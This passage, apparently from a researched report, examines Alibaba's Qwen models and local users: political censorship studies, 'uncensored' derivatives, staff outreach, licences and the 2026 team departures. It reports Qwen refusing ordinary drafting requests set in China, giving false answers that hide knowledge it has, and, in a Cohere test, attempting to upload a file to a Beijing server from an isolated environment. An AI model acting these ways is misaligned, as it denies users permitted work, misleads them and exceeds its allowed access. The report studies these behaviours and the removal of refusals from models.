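The first row is strong evidence that Chinese models treat China differently, since nothing else about the requests changed. It is weaker evidence about Qwen run at home, because it averages Qwen3.8 Max with Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi, and because Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. The third row is closer to what a home user would run, but its 15-point gap could come from Llama, Qwen or both.

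The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They also refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also removed posts that could lead to collective action more readily than posts that criticised officials. The models were less selective than the censors, however, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

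The models could usually tell the two kinds of request apart. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.8 Max to label the requests instead of carrying them out, it matched the researchers' labels on every item they compared. The model therefore does not refuse because it misunderstands what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be refusing broadly to limit their legal risk, that ordinary safety training may have spread to political topics, or that the training data may be responsible. Their tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

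In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set in a foreign democracy shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But evasive answers, such as advice to use official channels, rose from 2% to 23%. Counting only refusals would make the models look more open in Chinese than they are. This is consistent with what Lin found in Qwen2.

Qwen's answers can be closer to the Chinese government's position in English than in Chinese. The China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes asking Qwen in Chinese, Danish and English whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages public opinion, while the English one used phrases like those of China's foreign ministry, though this was only one question. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested models with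 questions about political figures, found that Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about those from other regions. Its refusal rate was highest in Arabic, so some of the variation between languages may have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

Figures for other Chinese models are a poor guide to Qwen because results vary widely between them. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked 145 sensitive questions in Chinese and found refusal rates from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, but they did not test Qwen. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, gave Qwen3-32B a far lower bias score than MiniMax-M2.7. However, a language model did the scoring, and it rated a closely related model as the least biased.

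### False answers and hidden knowledge

Qwen sometimes gives a false answer instead of refusing, so the user may not realize that anything is missing. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur traditions, for example, Qwen3-32B usually replied that the government had always protected them. It occasionally answered accurately, which suggested that the model had learned the facts but that its training suppressed them.

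To test this, the researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the main test. They then compiled more than 1,500 facts from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and had a Google model check the facts. Because they selected questions that tended to produce false answers, the results do not show how often Qwen gives false answers in general.

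A small Qwen3 model that can also read images gave 26% of the facts correctly across ten answers per question. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it gave 73%. That training included none of the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Showing a model truthful answers to unrelated questions also helped, including with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, whose answers originally scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No method removed every false answer.

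When the researchers showed the Qwen3 models their own answers as another model's work, the models were also good at spotting the false ones, nearly matching GPT-4.1-mini. A home user could therefore ask Qwen to check a doubtful answer in a new conversation, though an outside source would be safer.

Even ordinary chat training, with no emphasis on honesty, made Qwen's answers more truthful. Training on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. A derivative can therefore be more or less censored than the original Qwen model without its maker intending it.

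### What local users make of it

Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA already disliked refusals in general. It is unclear how many of them mind Chinese political censorship in particular, and much of the argument about it has taken place on other sites, such as Hacker News and Hugging Face.

Some users see the censorship as a minor flaw. Lin had long included a question about Tiananmen in personal tests of new models, and Chinese models always lost a point on it, but Lin considered this "not such a big deal" if a model was otherwise useful. That seems reasonable for programming. After Lin altered Qwen2 7B to remove most of its refusals, its overall score on a mixed set of tests barely changed, from 0.435 to 0.429, so its political behaviour seems largely separate from its general ability. The argument is weaker for writing and research, because the requests in Liu and colleagues'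 study were everyday drafting and planning tasks, and the Chinese models refused most of those set in China.

Others distrust the models more widely because of the censorship. In May 2025 Willison (2025) highlighted an argument by Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, that many companies cannot use Qwen, even on their own machines, because it is Chinese. The weights cannot send a company's data to Alibaba by themselves. But Lambert argued that because Alibaba keeps its training data closed, nobody can rule out hidden flaws in the code Qwen writes or a subtle political influence on its advice. The tests above confirm a political influence on answers to questions about China, but they did not cover sabotaged code. The same doubt applies to Llama, whose training data is also closed.

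A common reply to complaints about Qwen's censorship is that Western models have their own biases and refusals. In the Hugging Face discussion *This model's censorship is insane*, users complained about refusals by OpenAI's gpt-oss, while one called a large Qwen3 model's praise of the Communist Party "insane". There is good evidence for part of this reply. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found effects of training on text already filtered by Chinese censorship in every model it tested. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The American models in Liu and colleagues' study also refused more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because political organising there could endanger the user.

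However, the Chinese models refused requests set in China almost four times as often as the American ones, and Llama did far better than Qwen on Ko's Taiwan questions. Western models may still be more restrictive for other uses, such as horror fiction, which these political tests did not cover.

Local users can also change a model they dislike, or download a version someone else has changed. People publish "uncensored" derivatives, altered to remove refusals, and r/LocalLLaMA members share them. In early March 2026, one member announced an uncensored Qwen3.5 9B in GGUF format, and another replied, "Yassss thank you!"

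10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Chinese models were the source of 38% of these models and copies. Qwen accounted for 80% of that share, or about 30% of the total, roughly level with Llama. The Chinese share of new releases rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%.

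10a Labs attributes this growth mainly to Qwen's wide availability, so it does not measure anger at Chinese censorship. Some of the most productive makers of altered models still work mostly with Western ones, and the alterations tend to remove both political and safety refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using uncensored models from any source and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or malware.

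Removing refusals does not necessarily remove the political bias. Lin's altered Qwen2 refused about 20% of the sensitive questions, down from nearly all. But the original model had always declined to discuss the Xinjiang camps in English, and when Lin asked the altered one about them in English, it called them "a complete lie", as the original had done in Chinese.

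## How did Qwen's staff deal with the forum, and what changed in 2026?

Qwen's engineers answered users' questions in public and gave some toolmakers early access to new models, but there is little evidence that they did much of this on r/LocalLLaMA. In March 2026, Qwen's lead researcher and several colleagues left, and some forum members feared that Alibaba would stop publishing weights. Alibaba has continued to publish weights for models that run on home hardware, but not for some of its largest models.

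### Contact with users

The best-known member of the team was Junyang Lin, who led the research on Qwen until March 2026. (He is not the Leonard Lin who tested Qwen2 for censorship.) In late 2024, his Hugging Face profile listed his activity in threads that users had opened about Qwen models, with titles such as "The sample code could not run...", "fine-tuning" and "Maybe a silly question...". The list suggests that he helped with routine problems, though it doesn't show what he told people.

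Lin also posted on Hacker News. In a spring 2024 thread, he told another user that a point under discussion was about the base model, the version without chat training, and referred them to his explanation on X.

The team often used X for announcements. Willison quotes a July 2025 post there in which it described an update to Qwen3-30B-A3B as "Smarter, faster, and local deployment-friendly". AINews (2026) recorded the launch of Qwen3.8-Max on X in August 2026. Members of r/LocalLLaMA learn of these announcements when someone reposts them on the forum, but a repost doesn't mean anyone at Alibaba is reading the replies.

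Hugging Face hosts an archive of the forum's comments. In just over an hour of comments from 4 March 2026, when members were discussing Lin's departure, nobody identified themselves as Qwen staff. An hour is far too short to show that staff stayed away, since they may have posted at other times or under names that did not mention Alibaba.

### A request and a fault report

In the Hugging Face thread *When 32b?*, the user AlexBefest, who was checking the model collection every day, praised the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder and asked the developers for even an approximate release date for a 32B version. Someone later replied that the 32B model was out, though the exchange doesn't show that the request led to the release.

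However, Alibaba had already planned the 32B coding model. *Qwen 2.5*, Roucher's summary of the September 2024 launch, listed it as "on the way". The thread shows that people wanted the model and that someone answered them, but not that their request influenced Alibaba.

A fault report on r/LocalLLaMA led to a fix from outside Alibaba. Members complained that Qwen3-Coder-Next got stuck in loops when they used it with OpenCode, a program that lets a model read and edit files. To read part of a file, the model has to supply a path, a starting point (the offset) and a maximum length (the limit). One member explained that Qwen models often supplied these in a different order from the tool's definition. The software running the model enforced the defined order, so when the limit came early, it treated the request as finished and lost the offset. Without a starting point, the model might keep reading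 the same part of the file, which could explain the loops.

The member linked to a proposed change to ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp, that would make the software accept the arguments in any order for these models. Users could benefit from this workaround without waiting for Alibaba to retrain the models.

Volunteers' versions can also have their own faults. Another member, who had been using Unsloth's quantized copy of a small Qwen3.5 model, made a new copy from the original weights and reported that the model now wrote out its reasoning and seemed faster at the same level of quantization. It is therefore hard to tell from a forum complaint whether the problem lies in Alibaba's model, someone's conversion of it or the program running it.

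### Support for local tools

A new model often needs changes to the software that runs it, so home users may have to wait if toolmakers see it only on release day. For Qwen3, Alibaba arranged some support in advance. Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren, told the Chinese publication LatePost that vLLM and SGLang, both used mainly on servers, supported Qwen3 from the start. Pandaily published an English version of the interview as *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. Willison called the launch a case study in how to release a model effectively.

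Qwen's documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, also covers local use. It explains how to make good quantized GGUF files and how to train the models further with third-party tools. Alibaba publishes quantized versions itself, but this guidance helps volunteers make the many other sizes that forum members want.

Qwen seems to have grown closer to Unsloth, whose quantized files are popular on the forum. In September 2024, Unsloth's developer found faults in the Qwen2.5 files after their release and uploaded corrected copies. In December 2026, Unsloth thanked Qwen for "day zero access" to Qwen4-35B-A3B and offered GGUF files of the model at one to eight bits per parameter, as well as a version for Apple computers. Early access gives a toolmaker a chance to find faults like those in the Qwen2.5 files before thousands of people download them.

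On the same day, Hugging Face published its own launch article for the model, *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026). Its co-authors include Jun Kim, whose account name, Jundot, is also the name under which the program oMLX appears on GitHub. In March, oMLX's developer had recommended the program on r/LocalLLaMA to a member whose software kept cutting text out of long conversations. So at least one toolmaker active on the forum apparently helped present Qwen4, though through Hugging Face rather than Alibaba.

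This work probably helped forum members more than replies on Reddit would have, because many of them cannot use a new model until someone has converted it to GGUF and llama.cpp can run it.

### Why Alibaba gives models away

Someone who runs Qwen on their own graphics card pays Alibaba nothing. In his LatePost interview, conducted before Qwen3's release in April 2025, Zhou explained why the company still publishes weights. He also headed Tongyi Lab, the unit that develops Qwen, and Pandaily calls him the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models.

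His main reason was that free models encourage businesses to use AI. A company can try an open model without committing any money, and if the trial goes well, it will need computing power to run the model on a larger scale. Alibaba sells that computing power through its cloud business. Zhou said that models and the cloud had equal priority and that each would suffer if the other were weak. He also said that demand for Alibaba's service for running models already exceeded supply.

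This also explains why Alibaba Cloud offers models from its rival DeepSeek. Zhou described the cloud business as making many models run well and letting the customer choose. Alibaba can therefore earn money from an open model no matter who developed it, unlike a company that sells access only to its own model.

Zhou also expected that outside developers would improve the technology and that businesses would provide useful feedback. He argued that staying closed was the greater risk because open technology eventually at least catches up with closed technology, and he cited the Android phone system and the data-processing software Spark as examples. The interviewer quoted a remark by Harry Shum, Zhou's former colleague at Microsoft, that the company in first place always stays closed and the one in second place opens up. Zhou did not accept that openness was merely a tactic for catching up,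 and said Alibaba's managers had not argued heatedly about it.

These are an executive's public explanations, and two successful open projects do not show that open technology usually wins. But the commercial logic is plausible and fits the model sizes Alibaba chose. Zhou said the 4B model suited phones, the 8B suited PCs and cars, and the 32B was the size businesses liked best. Hobbyists with 24 GB cards may therefore have benefited from a model that Alibaba made largely for companies.

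Meta's releases that month suited them less. Interconnects' *Qwen 3*, an article in a newsletter about AI models, notes that models with around 32 billion parameters were very popular with users of open models, while the smallest Llama 4 had 109 billion in total. At 4.5 bits per parameter, that Llama model takes up about 61 GB, far more than a 24 GB card can hold.

Zhou was asked about reports that more than 20% of developers using Qwen had moved to DeepSeek. He said Alibaba had not seen significant migration. He added that nobody could expect exclusive loyalty from open-source developers, but that they would come to Qwen as long as its models kept improving.

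### The March 2026 departures

Just after midnight in Beijing on 4 March 2026, Lin wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Alibaba had released the small Qwen3.5 models about a day earlier. According to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, by 4 a.m. the post had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments, most of which expressed appreciation for the team and for open models.

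*Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the Chinese technology site 36Kr on what happened next. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), spoke at an emergency staff meeting that afternoon. About an hour after it began, Lin told colleagues on WeChat to carry on as planned, but did not say whether he would return. Several team members told 36Kr that Lin's leadership was one of the main reasons they had done so well with far fewer resources than their competitors.

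36Kr also named three colleagues who were leaving: Binyuan Hui, who led the coding models; Bowen Yu, who led post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant; and Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and on the vision and coding models. Many younger researchers resigned on the same day. Accounts of Hui's departure conflict. Geopolitechs reported that the head of Qwen's coding work had already left for Meta in January and that Lin had taken over the job.

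Lin gave no reason in his post. eWEEK's *Alibaba’s Qwen Tech Lead Steps Down After Major Model Push* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not explained the change or publicly named a clear successor. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* pointed to a reorganisation of the team, battles over resources and pressure to make money.

Willison had the impression that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but he had not confirmed it. Geopolitechs describes a narrower change, in which Zhou Hao, formerly of Google DeepMind, took over Yu's post-training role and reported to Zhou Jingren.

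Wu then set up a Foundation Model Task Force and promised to speed up investment in AI, according to dearhueman's *Alibaba's Qwen AI Chief Junyang Lin Resigns, Taking Key Team Members* (2026), which cites Reuters. Alibaba also said it would stay committed to open source. Lin later founded an AI company, with investment from Alibaba's rival Tencent.

On r/LocalLLaMA, several members worried less about Lin than about how his departure might affect future releases. One did not care who was on the team as long as good open models kept coming, but added "I think it's over", noting that Meta had changed its plans after its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left. Another thought that Alibaba's leaders did not understand why Qwen was successful and that Qwen would "do terribly as a closed model". A third guessed that the company wanted to stop publishing weights. Others discussed whether Chinese travel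 restrictions on AI specialists applied to Lin. These comments date from the first hours after the news, before many people had voted on them, so they do not show which view was most common.

The fear was understandable, since Willison describes Lin as key to the release of open Qwen models from 2024 onwards. But Zhou Jingren, who made the main decisions about open models, stayed in charge of the lab. Alibaba later published the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, several Qwen3.8 models and the first open Qwen4 model. None of this shows whether the models would have been better if Lin's team had stayed together.

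### Licences and closed flagships

Alibaba had kept some of its most capable models closed even before Lin left. Its terms since Qwen3 have varied with the model:

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 235B | April 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, with terms for large providers |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed |
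| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Unlike Apache 2.0, the Qwen3.8-Max licence sets special terms for large providers, probably because other cloud companies could otherwise compete with Alibaba by selling access to its largest open model. The terms are not aimed at hobbyists, few of whom could run the model anyway, since it would take up about 1,350 GB even at 4.5 bits per parameter.

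The number of model sizes matters more to the forum's users. 0dev's *Community Speculates on Shift in Alibaba's Qwen Model Release Strategy* describes an r/LocalLLaMA post about Alibaba releasing models more often but in fewer sizes at a time. 0dev's *Community Calls for Mid-Sized Qwen Models Over Trillion-Parameter Giants* describes a Reddit discussion in which users asked for models between 27B and 397B. Both articles are machine-written summaries, so they are weak evidence of what people said or how many agreed.

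Alibaba's releases did change. Qwen3 came out in eight sizes on one day. Qwen3.5 also had eight, from 0.8B to 397B, but Alibaba released them over a few weeks. The open Qwen3.8 models also came out separately, and Qwen4 has only one open size so far. Qwen3.8's 27B and 125B models and the new 35B are all in the size range those Reddit users asked for, but people with 8 GB graphics cards have gained little from them.

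Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max, without open weights, on 16 November after a limited preview. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3-Max was also closed, and Product Hunt, a site that lists new technology products, describes Qwen3.7-Max as proprietary. Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, with open weights. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens that users send to Qwen4-Max and $4.50 per million that it generates.

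Shum's remark that the leader stays closed does not fit Qwen4-Max well. By Alibaba's own figures, the model scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2). On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 (59.6) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 (67.2).

Stan also reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A model running at home could do this only if the user's software gave it internet access and permission to run commands. Cohere sells competing models, and one attempt does not show that Alibaba trained the model to do this. The incident is still a good reason to restrict what any local model can access, whichever country it comes from.

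Eighteen days after Qwen4-Max, Alibaba released the open model that home users were waiting for. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, reports that the company put the weights and an official 8-bit version on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, its own model-sharing site. The Qwen team said more open Qwen4 models were on the way.
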